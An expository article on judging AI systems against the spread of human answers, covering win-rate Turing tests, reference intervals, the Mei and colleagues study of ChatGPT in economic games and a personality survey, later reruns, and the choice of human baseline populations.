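# Judging AI behaviour against the spread of human answers

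## What it means to judge an AI by the spread of human answers

Most tests of artificial intelligence (AI) systems score answers against a key, but many questions have no key. People differ over how much of a windfall to share with a stranger, how rude a comment is, or how far to trust a business partner, and none of them is plainly wrong. To evaluate an AI on such questions, a researcher can also ask a group of people, called the *reference population*, and compare the two sets of answers. Some evaluations measure how close the AI comes to the human average. Others pass the AI if its answers fall anywhere inside the *human range*, a stated part of the human distribution such as the middle 95% of answers.

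Researchers make these comparisons to check how a system behaves and to find out whether simulated respondents could replace human ones in surveys and economic models. The systems are mostly large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from large amounts of text and produce new text piece by piece. Answering like a person can mean several things, and an AI may do so in one sense but not another.

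### Four verdicts on the same answers

Suppose a researcher gives each of 100 people $100 and lets them decide how much to hand to a stranger, who has no say. Economists call this the dictator game. In this invented example, 45 people give nothing and 40 give $50. Of the other 15, six give $10, four give $20, three give $40 and two give all $100.

A *distribution* shows how many people gave each answer. The mean of this one is $24.60, and its *mode*, the most common answer, is $0. A *percentile* marks a place in the answers when they are sorted from lowest to highest. The 97.5th percentile here is $50, which means 97.5% of people gave $50 or less. The 2.5th percentile is $0, so the middle 95% of answers runs from $0 to $50.

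Nobody gave the mean, or any other amount between $20 and $40. Most people either keep everything or split the money evenly, so the average describes neither group.

Suppose several AIs play the game many times. The table uses four separate pass rules: the AI's mean is within $5 of the human mean; at least 95% of its answers are between $0 and $50; its most common answer is also the most common human answer; or it gives each amount about as often as people do, which is a *distribution match*.

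| What the AI does | Near the mean | In the middle 95% | Same mode | Distribution match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives $25 | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Always gives $0 | fail | pass | pass | fail |
| Always gives $50 | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| Gives $0 three times in four, otherwise $100 | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Gives each amount as often as people do | pass | pass | pass | pass |

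The distribution match is the strictest rule, and here an AI that meets it also meets the others. The range includes the gap between the two camps, so an AI that always gives $25 passes even though no human gave that answer. *Typicality*, meaning how common an answer is in the reference population, would catch this because the typicality of $25 is zero.

Typicality has a weakness of its own, which shows up in real data. Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, compared eight LLMs with ten "decision models", systems that return a probability for each option on a fixed list instead of writing text. One of their measures comes from the behavioural Turing test that Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues ran on ChatGPT. It works by drawing one answer from the model and one from a random person. The model wins if its answer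 is the more common of the two among people:

W = Pr(pₐ > pₕ)

where pₐ is the share of people who gave the model's answer and pₕ the share who gave the drawn person's answer. In the illustration, the AI that always gives $0 wins 55% of the time, because it beats everyone who gave something and ties with the rest. A human drawn from the same 100 people wins only about 32% of the time. By this measure the most monotonous player is more human than the humans.

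Saxena and colleagues found that several LLMs had higher win rates than people across seven roles in five economic games, but did badly on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability one would have to move, and how far, to turn the model's distribution into the human one. The four leading decision models came closer to people than the LLMs did on that measure in 79 of 80 pairwise comparisons, although every LLM had a higher win rate than the decision models. In a survey of how US households would adjust their spending after a change in earnings, most of the LLMs fitted the human answers worse than a uniform spread over the seven options. The human data were already public when developers trained these models, which should have made matching easier.

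The gap between average and spread also appears in tasks that don't involve money. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) tested 34 models on phonemic fluency, a task in which people list words that begin with a given letter. Many models produced a plausible average number of words, but none, alone or in combination, reproduced the full human variability.

### Variation between people and within one

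A distribution of human answers contains two kinds of variation. *Between-person variation* is the difference among people who each answer once. *Within-person variation* is the difference among repeated answers by one person, or by one model under one prompt. Laboratory medicine has long distinguished between the two. Coskun (2024) explains in *Diagnosis Based on Population Data versus Personalized Data* that a healthy person's blood values fluctuate around a set point, and that set points differ from person to person. A laboratory range built from one sample per person therefore contains both kinds of variation. So does the range in the $100 game, since a donor who gave $50 on Monday might have given $40 on Tuesday.

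Random sampling gives a language model a counterpart to within-person variation. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore yield $0 on one run and $50 on the next. When a setting called temperature is near zero, the software almost always takes the likeliest piece. At higher temperatures, it chooses less likely pieces more often.

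Repeated runs of one model can vary far less than answers from different people. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, Brousse and Radpour (2026) asked 108 people to rate, from 1 to 5, the ability of a person described in a short sentence containing "even" or "only". They gave the same sentences to the model Llama 3.3 70B, running each prompt 20 times at a temperature of 1.0. For the "only" sentences, people's ratings averaged 4.31, while the model answered 5 every time. Varying the temperature from 0 to 2 on a subset of the sentences hardly changed its answers, because random sampling adds little variety when nearly all the probability is on one option. They conclude that repeated runs show noise around one fixed judgement, whereas people interpret the sentences differently from one another. They tested one model on one narrow task, but the pattern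 also appears in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026). In that paper's sharing game, players could give up to 30 cents to a person whom the researchers presented in one of two ways. The median human gift was 0 cents in one condition and 15 in the other. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's medians were the same, but within each condition it gave the identical amount on every trial.

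Models can also vary too much. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) gave personality questionnaires to people and to four models. People's scores were very stable when they retook the questionnaire, while the models' scores varied over 100 runs. How much a model should vary depends on whether it is standing in for a population or for one person, and the same model may vary too little for the first and too much for the second.

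### One more person, a whole population, or a seat on a panel

An evaluator can treat an AI as one more person, claiming only that its answers could have come from some member of the reference population. Each person gives one answer to the $100 game, so the evaluator has no reason to demand a spread from the AI. The AI that always gives $50 does well by this standard because forty people also gave $50. A human range or a typicality score suits this kind of comparison, with the reservations already described.

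An economist who wants to simulate 1,000 households is giving the AI a different job. It must stand in for a population, so its answers need to reproduce the human spread. An AI that always gives $50 would predict that every stranger goes home with money, when 45 in 100 go home with none. The suitable test is whether the distribution of the AI's answers matches the human one. Saxena and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two roles with a field experiment in which job applicants chose between a standard office job and a more flexible one at varying wages. As the wage gap changed, the share of people choosing each job shifted gradually, but most LLMs switched abruptly from one job to the other at some point. An individual applicant might well switch that way, but in a labour market made of identical applicants, everyone would switch at once.

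Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, compared twelve models with humans in several games using an *equivalence test*, which an AI passes only if the data rule out a difference larger than a margin fixed beforehand. In a game where players contribute to a common pool over ten rounds, eight of eleven models made first-round contributions within the margin of the human figure, but no model matched human contributions by the end of the game. Some of the study's human benchmarks are single averages, such as a mean gift of 28% of the endowment in the dictator game. That average may combine two distinct groups of people, so a model could match it while behaving like neither group. For another game, in which players request an amount of money between 11 and 20, the benchmark is the full distribution of choices.

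The remaining role is that of a panel member. Companies and researchers often have several people label the same material, for instance by marking which comments are abusive, and may want an AI to take over from one of them. Matching the distribution of human answers is not enough. Suppose three people read 100 comments and each marks about 20 as abusive, mostly the same 20. An AI that marks 20 entirely different comments matches the human proportions but would undermine the panel's work. The evaluator therefore has to measure agreement comment by comment, using a *replacement test*, which checks whether the AI can take one person's place among human raters.

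### Scoring against people and scoring against a standard

Educational testing has dealt with a version of this problem for decades. In *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (ASCD, 2014), the testing specialist James Popham traces the discussion to Robert Glaser, a psychologist who had tested bomber-crew trainees during the Second World War. The military scored each trainee against earlier trainees. This *norm-referenced* scoring worked well for picking the best candidates for a limited number of places. Glaser later worked on teaching methods so effective that almost every student did well. Teachers learned nothing from ranking students whose scores were all near perfect, and in 1963 Glaser proposed *criterion-referenced* scoring, which compares a student with a description of what there is to learn. *Comments on criterion-referenced testing* (Livingston, 1980) quotes Glaser as saying that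 such measures "depend on an absolute standard of quality".

Popham gives the example of a spelling test drawn from 250 difficult words. Under a criterion-referenced interpretation, a student who spells 90% of the words correctly has mastered 90% of the list. Under a norm-referenced interpretation, the same student might be at the 78th percentile or the 30th, depending on how everyone else did. Popham insists that these labels describe interpretations, not tests, since the same scores can be interpreted either way.

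Passing an AI because it falls within the human range is a norm-referenced judgement, which compares the AI with people but does not assess whether those people did well. In the $100 game, that comparison may be all an evaluator can make. If the task were to report one's earnings truthfully, an evaluator could also apply a fixed standard, and an AI at the human median might fail it. Comparing an AI with people also cannot establish whether humanlike conduct is a good aim for an AI.

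The closest precedent for the "middle 95%" comes from medicine. Laboratories print a *reference interval* beside a blood test result, usually the middle 95% of values from a defined group of healthy people. Timbrell (2024), in *The Role and Limitations of the Reference Interval Within Clinical Chemistry*, dates the idea to work that Gräsbeck and Saris presented in 1969. Until then, laboratories had used their own "normal ranges", often from poorly defined groups of patients, and the word "normal" misled people because it could mean healthy, common or desirable. A widely used guideline calls for at least 120 people. With 120, the interval contains 114 of them and leaves three beyond each end.

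By construction, 5% of healthy people fall outside the interval on any one medical test. If ten tests are independent, a healthy person has a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance of falling inside the interval on all of them. Likewise, an evaluator who requires an AI to stay within the middle 95% of human answers on each of ten unrelated questions sets a rule that around 40% of the reference population would fail. The choice of 95% has no deep theoretical basis. Timbrell reports a proposal to use 99.9% instead, which would cut the false alarms over ten tests to about 1%, but the limits would then depend on very rare values that a small sample captures poorly.

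Besides reference intervals, doctors use *decision limits* to diagnose some conditions. A decision limit is a threshold based on data from patients, and it works much like a criterion-referenced standard. In Coskun's example, the cutoff for diabetes is a fasting glucose of 126 mg/dL, which is higher than the upper end of the healthy interval, so a patient can be unusual without being ill. An AI outside the human range is like a patient whose glucose falls between those two values, unusual in a way that may or may not matter.

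### Turing's test, where a person decides

All of these methods compare an AI's answers with human answers. In the best-known test of humanlike behaviour, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a human judge instead converses by text with hidden partners and decides which is the machine. The judge relies on a personal sense of how people talk rather than a computed distribution of human answers.

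In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the three-party version of the test, in which a judge chats with a person and an AI at the same time and must say which is the person. A judge who guessed at random would pick the AI as the human half the time. After five-minute conversations, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time and LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time. Both models had a "persona" prompt, which told them to play an introverted young person familiar with internet culture and slang. When the models had only a basic instruction that they were in a Turing test, their rates fell to 36% and 38%, so they did not pass reliably without the persona. Judges picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

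The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026, along with a replication. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) describes the replication, in which 205 new people took part and conversations lasted 15 minutes. Judges picked GPT-5 with a persona as the human 59% of the time. They tended to take typing errors, gaps in knowledge and informal directness as signs of a person. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says of the test, "Increasingly, it's measuring humanlikeness."

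Judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time and the real person only 27%, so GPT-4.5 fitted their idea of a human better than the humans did. This resembles the win rate in the economic games, where a player that always gives the most common answer outscores people. But the Turing result depends on what judges expect of humans, which may not match how people behave.

In *A Statistical Turing Test for Generative Models*, Helm, Priebe and Yang (2023) argue that judges vary too much for "passing" to have a clear meaning, so they replace the judge with a calculation. An automatic detector tries to sort human from machine content, and the machine passes if the best available detector reduces the error rate of chance guessing by no more than a set fraction, τ. If chance guessing is wrong 50% of the time and the best detector is wrong 45% of the time, the reduction is one tenth, and the machine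 passes at τ = 0.1. The evaluator must still choose which humans to compare the machine with. In one of their examples, the human content could be paintings by Monet, by the impressionists as a group, or by students in a class on impressionism. Machine paintings that no detector can tell from one of these sets may be easy to tell from another.

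## A full example: ChatGPT against 108,314 people in games and a personality survey

In the best-known evaluation of this kind, Mei, Xie and colleagues gave ChatGPT the economic games and personality questionnaire that more than 100,000 people had already completed. They published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* as *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans* (2024). The preprint, *A Turing Test* (2023), includes the full methods, and its abstract describes ChatGPT-4 as "statistically indistinguishable from a random human". The Santa Fe Institute, where one of the researchers works, repeated this description in a news brief.

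"ChatGPT-4" and "ChatGPT-3" were the March 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and OpenAI has since replaced both many times. But later evaluations have reused the study's games, human data and scoring rule, and the rule has a flaw that is easiest to see in the original results.

### The people, the games and the chatbots

The human answers came from two existing datasets. In the first, 88,595 people played the games on MobLab, a platform for classroom economics experiments, between 2015 and 2023. Most were college or high school students, and more than half of the game sessions took place in the United States. In the second, 19,719 people aged 13 and over took an online personality test.

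The six games were:

- In the dictator game, one player divides $100 with another, who has no say.
- In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split of $100, and both players get nothing if the responder rejects it.
- In the trust game, an investor sends any part of $100 to a banker, the amount triples on the way, and the banker decides how much to return.
- In the bomb risk game, a player chooses how many of 100 boxes to open and earns money for each one, but loses everything if a hidden bomb is in any of them.
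- In the public goods game, four players each put any part of $20 into a common pot, and every player then receives half of the pot's total.
- In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, for five rounds. If both cooperate, each gets $400. If both defect, each gets $300. If only one defects, the defector gets $700 and the other gets nothing.

The ultimatum and trust games have two roles each, which makes eight roles in all. Each chatbot played each role in 30 sessions, except that the researchers collected 80 answers for the bomb game and 90 for the prisoner's dilemma. They used the default settings, including a temperature of 1 and an instruction telling the chatbot that it was a helpful assistant. The money was fictitious. The researchers dropped about 13% of ChatGPT-3's dictator, ultimatum and trust sessions because it didn't give a usable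 answer.

### How the test picks a winner

The test uses the win rate described earlier, which compares one randomly drawn chatbot answer with one randomly drawn human answer. The answer that is more common among people wins. If the two are equally common, usually because they are the same, they tie. Mei and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times for every role. As a baseline, they also compared two randomly drawn human answers.

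Averaged over the eight roles, ChatGPT-4 won 45.2% of the comparisons, tied 23.5% and lost 31.3%. ChatGPT-3 won 30.0%, tied 24.7% and lost 45.3%. A randomly drawn human compared with another human won 39.5%, tied 21.1% and lost 39.5%. The researchers concluded that ChatGPT-4 passed and ChatGPT-3 failed.

ChatGPT-4's answers were, on average, at least as common among humans as a random person's answers. This describes the result better than "indistinguishable" does, because ChatGPT-4 won clearly more often than a person would, which alone distinguishes it from people.

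The average also hides large differences between roles:

| Role | What ChatGPT-4 usually did | Wins | Ties | Losses | Wins for a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | Gave $50 every time | 45.6% | 20.6% | 33.9% | 39.7% |
| Ultimatum proposer | Offered $50 every time | 66.1% | 33.9% | 0% | 39.6% |
| Ultimatum responder | Accepted as little as $1, or held out for $50 | 38.8% | 18.6% | 42.6% | 41.3% |
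| Trust investor | Invested $50 | 24.8% | 10.0% | 65.2% | 42.4% |
| Trust banker | Returned the investment plus half the profit | 53.0% | 18.6% | 28.4% | 41.3% |
| Public goods | Contributed $10 | 63.4% | 20.6% | 15.9% | 42.9% |
| Bomb risk | Opened 50 boxes | 66.0% | 18.5% | 15.5% | 43.7% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperated | 3.8% | 45.9% | 50.3% | 24.8% |

ChatGPT-4 split the money evenly as both dictator and ultimatum game proposer, but its scores in the two roles were very different. People most often offer $50 in the ultimatum game, so ChatGPT-4 never lost there. In the dictator game, where the other player can't refuse, ChatGPT-4 lost to about a third of people because they gave a more common amount than $50.

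As the investor in the trust game, ChatGPT-4 usually sent half its money and never sent more. People tended towards the extremes, and one sizeable group sent everything. Few people chose a moderate amount, so ChatGPT-4's investments lost almost two draws in three, even though they sound reasonable.

ChatGPT-4 did worst in the prisoner's dilemma. It cooperated in the first round 91.7% of the time, compared with 45.1% for people. With only two options, the win and loss rates are easy to check. Defection is the more common human choice, at 54.9%, so the chatbot wins only if it defects and the drawn person cooperates:

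0.083 × 0.451 ≈ 0.038, or 3.8%

It loses whenever it cooperates and the person defects:

0.917 × 0.549 ≈ 0.503, or 50.3%

Although people were split almost evenly here, a player who always cooperates can never win a draw, because the test only measures which of two answers is more common, not by how much. An answer that 45% of people give does as badly against the leading answer as one that nobody gives.

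### Why the most common answer wins

The reverse is also true, since a player who always gives the most common answer can never lose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50% of people choose A, 30% choose B and 20% choose C. An AI that always picks A wins when the drawn person chose B or C, which is 50% of the time, and ties the other 50%.

Now take an AI that copies people perfectly and gives A, B and C in exactly the human proportions. Half the time it answers A, which wins 50% of draws. It answers B 30% of the time, and B beats only C, so it wins 20% of draws. The remaining 20% of its answers are C, which never wins. Its overall win rate is:

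0.5 × 50% + 0.3 × 20% + 0.2 × 0% = 31%

The perfect copy ties when both draws give the same answer, which happens 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38% of the time, and it loses the remaining 31%. It does much worse than the AI that always answers A. Every B or C answer lowers the average, so no mixture of answers can beat always answering A. This holds for any number of options.

Mei and colleagues mention that an AI choosing the most common human action can only win or tie. ChatGPT-4 did this as proposer in the ultimatum game. It made the same offer in every session, which happened to be the most common human offer, and it won 66.1% of draws and tied the rest. People, who made many different offers, won 39.6%.

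A high win rate is therefore evidence that an AI usually gives popular answers. It can't show that the AI behaves like a population. A score above the human baseline is evidence against that, because an AI that matched the population would score the same as people do.

### An interrogator who knows the AI's habits

In a footnote, Mei and colleagues consider a better-informed interrogator, who knows how often people give each answer and also how often the AI does. Such an interrogator can use Bayes' rule. If a human and an AI are equally likely beforehand, the chance that an answer came from the human is

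p / (p + q)

where p is the share of people who give that answer and q is the share of the AI's answers that match it.

In the invented example, the AI that always says A has q = 1 for A and q = 0 for B and C. An answer of A is then human with probability 0.5 / 1.5, or one third, and an answer of B or C is certainly human, so always saying A now reveals the AI. According to the footnote, the constant AI "would always lose". That is slightly too strong for a single draw, because half the time the person also says A and the interrogator can only guess. But if the interrogator sees five answers from the AI and one from each of five people, guessing is necessary only when all five people say A, which has a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

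For the perfect copy, p equals q for every answer, so the formula always gives one half and the interrogator can do no better than chance. The two scoring methods therefore rank the AIs in opposite orders, with the constant AI first under the published test and the copy first under the informed one.

The difference matters for the real data too. ChatGPT-4 gave $50 every time in the dictator game, and judging by its tie rate, about 21% of people did the same. An interrogator who knew this and saw a gift of $50 would estimate a 17% chance (0.206 / 1.206) that the giver was human.

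The researchers kept to the uninformed version because they thought it closer to Turing's idea, in which the interrogator has no record of the machine's habits. That is a fair reading of Turing, but an evaluator normally has the AI's answers. The informed version uses them, as does the automatic detector that Helm and colleagues proposed.

### The personality survey

The questionnaire measures the "Big Five" personality traits that psychologists commonly use. It has 50 statements, such as "I am the life of the party", with ten for each trait. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers repeated every statement until they had 30 valid ratings from each chatbot. ChatGPT-3 gave an invalid response about 30% of the time on the statements about conscientiousness.

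There was no drawing of pairs this time. The researchers worked out what percentage of people each chatbot outscored:

| Trait | ChatGPT-4 | ChatGPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 53.4% | 49.4% |
| Neuroticism | 41.3% | 45.4% |
| Agreeableness | 32.4% | 17.2% |
| Conscientiousness | 62.7% | 47.1% |
| Openness | 37.9% | 5.0% |

All ten scores lie within the middle 95% of human scores, so both chatbots pass a human-range rule on every trait. ChatGPT-3's openness score was higher than only 5.0% of people's, which would have put it exactly on the boundary of a middle-90% rule.

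On the personality questionnaire, both chatbots scored as less agreeable than the median person, but both cooperated more than people did in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. Mei and colleagues included both measures because they regard agreeableness as distinct from a tendency to cooperate. An evaluator who had used only the questionnaire could easily have expected the chatbots to cooperate less than people.

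### Were the chatbots more generous than people?

Mei and colleagues found that where the chatbots differed from people, they were mostly more altruistic and cooperative. In the dictator game, people gave away an average of $25.68, ChatGPT-3 gave $35.17 and ChatGPT-4 gave $50. Many people kept everything as dictators, returned nothing as bankers or contributed nothing to the common pot, but the chatbots never did any of these.

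Cooperating could cost ChatGPT-4 money. Against a randomly drawn person in the first round of the prisoner's dilemma, it would earn an average of $205 and its partner $531, while two people playing each other would earn $345 each. When its partner defected in the first round, ChatGPT-4 retaliated in the second, switching to defection in every session it had started by cooperating. But by the third round it was cooperating again in 25 of 30 sessions, even with a partner who kept defecting.

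The ultimatum game is weaker evidence of generosity because people often reject low offers, so offering half the money also makes financial sense. ChatGPT-4 earned an average of $45.98 as proposer, compared with $33.51 for people. A completely selfish player who knew how people respond would have offered about the same.

To summarise these tendencies, the researchers estimated what each player seemed to be maximising. They assumed that a player values an outcome at

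b × own payoff + (1 − b) × partner's payoff

where b = 1 is pure selfishness and b = 0 is pure selflessness. For each value of b, they calculated the best result available against human partners and measured how far the player's actual choices fell short of it. The best-fitting value was 0.5 for both chatbots, as if they were maximising the total payoff, and 0.6 for people.

That gap is small, and the method measures it imprecisely. People's average squared error was almost the same at b = 0.6 (0.04) as at b = 0.5 (0.05). Every split in the dictator game adds up to $100, so a player with b = 0.5 is equally happy with all of them, and the error at 0.5 is zero whatever the player does. The same is true of the banker, and together these two roles pull everyone's average towards 0.5.

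Because the formula ignores how a fixed total is divided, the researchers also tried a version that uses square roots of the payoffs, which favours more equal splits. In that version, the dictator game did distinguish the players, with a best fit of about 0.7 for people and 0.5 for ChatGPT-4. In the ultimatum game, the best fit for all three was 1.0, which means pure selfishness.

Generosity also depended on the wording of the prompt. ChatGPT-3's average gift as dictator rose from $35.20 to $46.20 when the researchers asked it to explain its choice, and to $41.70 when a game host was present. As ultimatum responder, ChatGPT-4 mostly accepted $1 when told to act as a mathematician and mostly demanded $50 when told to act as a legislator. These results apply to a particular prompt, and a different one might have moved the chatbot to another part of the human distribution.

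Mei and colleagues suggest that altruistic chatbots may suit negotiation, dispute resolution and caregiving. A University of Michigan Q&A by Wadley goes further and says that the findings should increase people's trust in AI for such work. The games give limited support for this. A chatbot loses nothing by giving away fictitious money, and a negotiator who always splits the difference may serve the other side better than the client.

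### One subject, many sessions

The study compares variation in each chatbot's repeated answers with variation mainly between people, tens of thousands of them. Mei and colleagues point out that a difference between the two distributions is therefore "not informative" in itself. A chatbot's narrow spread may be similar to what one person would produce if asked the same question 30 times, but we can't tell from the human data because it mostly has one answer per person.

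They also say the narrow spread could still matter because a chatbot deals with huge numbers of people. One person with fixed habits affects a few others, but a chatbot's habits could crowd out the variety that would exist if many different people made the decisions.

*AI Behavioral Science*, a later set of slides by Mei, Xie and colleagues, repeats that the default chatbot is "just one subject" and describes how to get a wider range of behaviour from it by giving it background instructions that describe different kinds of people. A prompt that begins "You are naturally generous" leads to gifts of about 70% in the dictator game, while one describing an assertive person who puts their own benefit first leads to about 30%. With enough such prompts, a model can cover much of the human distribution. But the researcher decides how many generous and selfish characters to include, so a good match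 partly reflects the choice of prompts.

The researchers name two more limits. The players were students, so other groups might have given a different baseline. The chatbots were particular versions of a fast-changing technology, so the researchers present the results as an illustration of a testing method, not as a general description of AI.

### Reruns on newer chatbots

In December 2024, much of the same team applied the test to five families of chatbots. For *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2024) collected 50 answers per game from each model and compared them with the same human data. They added the Wasserstein distance because the original test misses the spread of behaviour.

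| Player | Wins | Ties | Losses | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.4% | 29.5% | 24.1% | 22.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 41.6% | 22.4% | 36.0% | 20.5 |
| GPT-4o | 40.6% | 22.2% | 37.2% | 24.0 |
| A random human | 39.5% | 21.0% | 39.5% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.3% | 20.2% | 43.5% | 20.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 29.9% | 17.2% | 52.9% | 22.2 |

Xie and colleagues write that all five models showed a remarkable ability to pass, but Claude and Gemini won less often than a random human. ChatGPT-3 had failed in 2023 with almost the same win rate as Gemini. Llama had by far the best win rate and Gemini the worst, yet they were equally far from the human distribution. Of the 17 model versions in the study, a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 was the closest to people, probably because its choices were relatively diverse. Llama and Mistral were much closer to each other, at a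 distance of 4.5, than any model was to people.

The models had different quirks. Gemini often offered $90 or more as ultimatum proposer. In the bomb game, GPT-4o opened an average of 14 boxes, down from 58 for its predecessor, ChatGPT-4. The same developer's models had gone from slightly bold to very cautious in about a year. Llama, Claude and Mistral cooperated every time in the prisoner's dilemma and therefore never won a draw.

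The group's newest work, *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), moves away from the win rate. It tested 20 models, partly on the MobLab data. The models had to predict how people would play, rather than play as themselves. The researchers scored predictions of first-round play by their Wasserstein distance from the human answers. Resampling the human answers gave a distance of about 2.0, which is roughly the best score a model could get. Even when predicting human play, the newest general models in the study were far from the human distribution, with Gemini 3.1 Pro scoring 21.3, GPT-5.6 Sol 24.9 and Claude Opus 5 26.7. The best result, 16.3, came from a small model that other researchers had trained on social-science survey data.

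In another of the benchmark's tasks, a model is given a player's earlier rounds and predicts that player's next move. Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average error of 17.7 on a scale from 0 to 100. Doing well on this task requires telling players apart, so predicting the most popular move for everyone isn't enough.

Saxena and colleagues, who are outside the original group, ran the most recent repeat of the test. They used five of the six games and calculated the win rates exactly instead of drawing 10,000 pairs. They left out the prisoner's dilemma, the game in which ChatGPT-4 did worst. Dropping that game from the 2023 results would raise ChatGPT-4's average win rate from 45.2% to about 51%, but the human baseline only from 39.5% to about 42%. With so few roles, the average depends heavily on which games an evaluator picks.

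Newer models also complicate the finding about generosity. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games and found that cooperation varied by developer and model generation. In the prisoner's dilemma, none of Bin Tareaf's twelve models cooperated at a rate within the human range of 20% to 50%. Some cooperated far more than people do, as ChatGPT-4 had, and the rest never cooperated.

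## Choosing whose answers form the baseline

ChatGPT-4 gave away half its money in the dictator game, while the mostly student players in Mei and colleagues' data gave about a quarter. How much more altruistic than people this makes it look depends on which people it is compared with. *The Weirdest People in the World?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010) describes a comparison in which first-year undergraduates gave an average of 32% and non-student adults in Missouri gave 47%. A gift of 50% is 24 percentage points above the average in Mei and colleagues' data but only 3 points above the Missouri average. This comparison is rough, because the experiments differed in other ways too.

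### Six possible populations

Students are cheap to recruit, and because universities have tested them for decades, an evaluator can often reuse existing data. But students are young and well educated, and most have little experience of adult working life.

Paid online workers, hired through sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, are more varied in age and occupation. They also do much of the labelling that companies hope to hand to AI, so they are the natural baseline for that job. But they include few people from some groups. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) points out that almost none of the workers who rated answers for OpenAI's InstructGPT models were 65 or older. Some workers also now submit answers written by AI.

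In a national probability sample, everyone in the country has a known chance of selection, so researchers can estimate how well the sample represents the country. They correct remaining imbalances with weights. For example, if people over 65 made up 20% of adults but only 10% of respondents, each of their answers would count double. Such a sample is the best basis for a claim about "Americans" or "Danes". It is also expensive, so evaluators usually have to rely on questions that a survey organisation has already asked.

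A national sample may include few of the people an AI will serve. If a company builds a homework helper for 14-year-olds, the answers of 14-year-olds and their parents are a better guide to whether its behaviour will seem strange to users than the answers of a typical adult. An AI can also affect people who don't use it, such as pedestrians near a self-driving car, who have no choice about being exposed to it as its passengers do.

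Trained professionals are a sensible baseline when an AI would do work that requires training. Someone who consults an AI about a rash wants to know how it compares with a doctor, not with the public. Professionals are scarce and expensive to recruit, so samples of them tend to be small.

Finally, an evaluator can pick people for good conduct, such as drivers with clean records or employees whom colleagues consider honest. Staying within the range of these people's answers is more demanding than staying within the range of everyone's. Because the evaluator selects people using their own idea of good conduct, the baseline is partly a fixed standard.

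### How much the answers differ

Henrich and colleagues cite an analysis of leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007, in which 96% of participants came from Western industrialised countries and 68% from the United States alone. Western industrialised countries have 12% of the world's population. In the leading social psychology journal, two thirds of the American samples consisted entirely of psychology students. Henrich and colleagues call these populations WEIRD, for Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic.

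"The weirdest people in the world?" argues that WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) people are a poor guide to humanity because they are often at one end of the human distribution. Two large projects ran the ultimatum game and related games in 23 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. In results from 15 societies, US adults who were not students made the highest average offers in the dictator game, nearly double those of the Hadza in Tanzania and the Tsimane in Bolivia, and the second-highest in the ultimatum game.

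People also differed in which offers they refused. In almost half of the societies, players became more willing to reject an ultimatum offer as it rose further above an even split, a pattern researchers had not seen in undergraduates. An AI that turned down $80 out of $100 would seem to be malfunctioning if compared with American students, but some people in other societies would also refuse that offer.

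Students also differ from older people in their own country. Henrich and colleagues report that undergraduates consistently show the least trust, fairness and cooperation of the groups compared in these games. Offers change with age until about 24, and measures of trust level off near 30. A student baseline will therefore tend to make a generous AI look unusually generous.

These differences do not appear everywhere. A review covering more than 7,000 studies found that students and other adults differed on about half of the phenomena it examined, so a student sample may serve well enough for the other half. The Big Five personality traits also emerge from questionnaires in most of the 51 countries studied. But Henrich and colleagues found no reliable rule for predicting where differences will appear. Even a simple visual illusion that strongly affects American undergraduates has no measurable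 effect on San foragers of the Kalahari.

Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, accept that psychologists recruit too narrowly, but suggest that people in different societies may interpret economic games differently rather than having deeply different psychologies. Someone who takes the dictator game for a request for charity is answering a different question from someone who takes it for a lucky win. If Baumard and Sperber are right, a human range drawn from many societies may mix answers to different questions, and an evaluator should ask participants what they thought the game was about.

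### Which people language models resemble

*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared one of OpenAI's GPT models with 94,278 people in 65 countries. The human answers came from the World Values Survey, which asks representative samples of adults about subjects such as religion, family, trust and politics. The researchers asked GPT each of the same questions 1,000 times and, after cleaning the data, had 262 variables to compare.

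GPT's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, followed by a cluster that included Canada, Great Britain, Australia and Germany. They were farthest from those of people in Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. For each country, Atari and colleagues calculated how strongly GPT's answers correlated with the average human answers. They then compared these correlations with an existing measure of cultural distance from the United States, which was available for 49 countries. GPT's resemblance to a country's people tended to weaken as that distance grew, with a correlation of −0.70. Cultural distance therefore accounts for about half of the variation between countries in how well GPT matched them (0.70² = 0.49).

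Even the closest country's answers did not match GPT's. GPT was an outlier from every country on two of the 20 main dimensions along which the countries' answers varied. The correlations also use national averages, so they don't show whether GPT reproduced the disagreements within any country.

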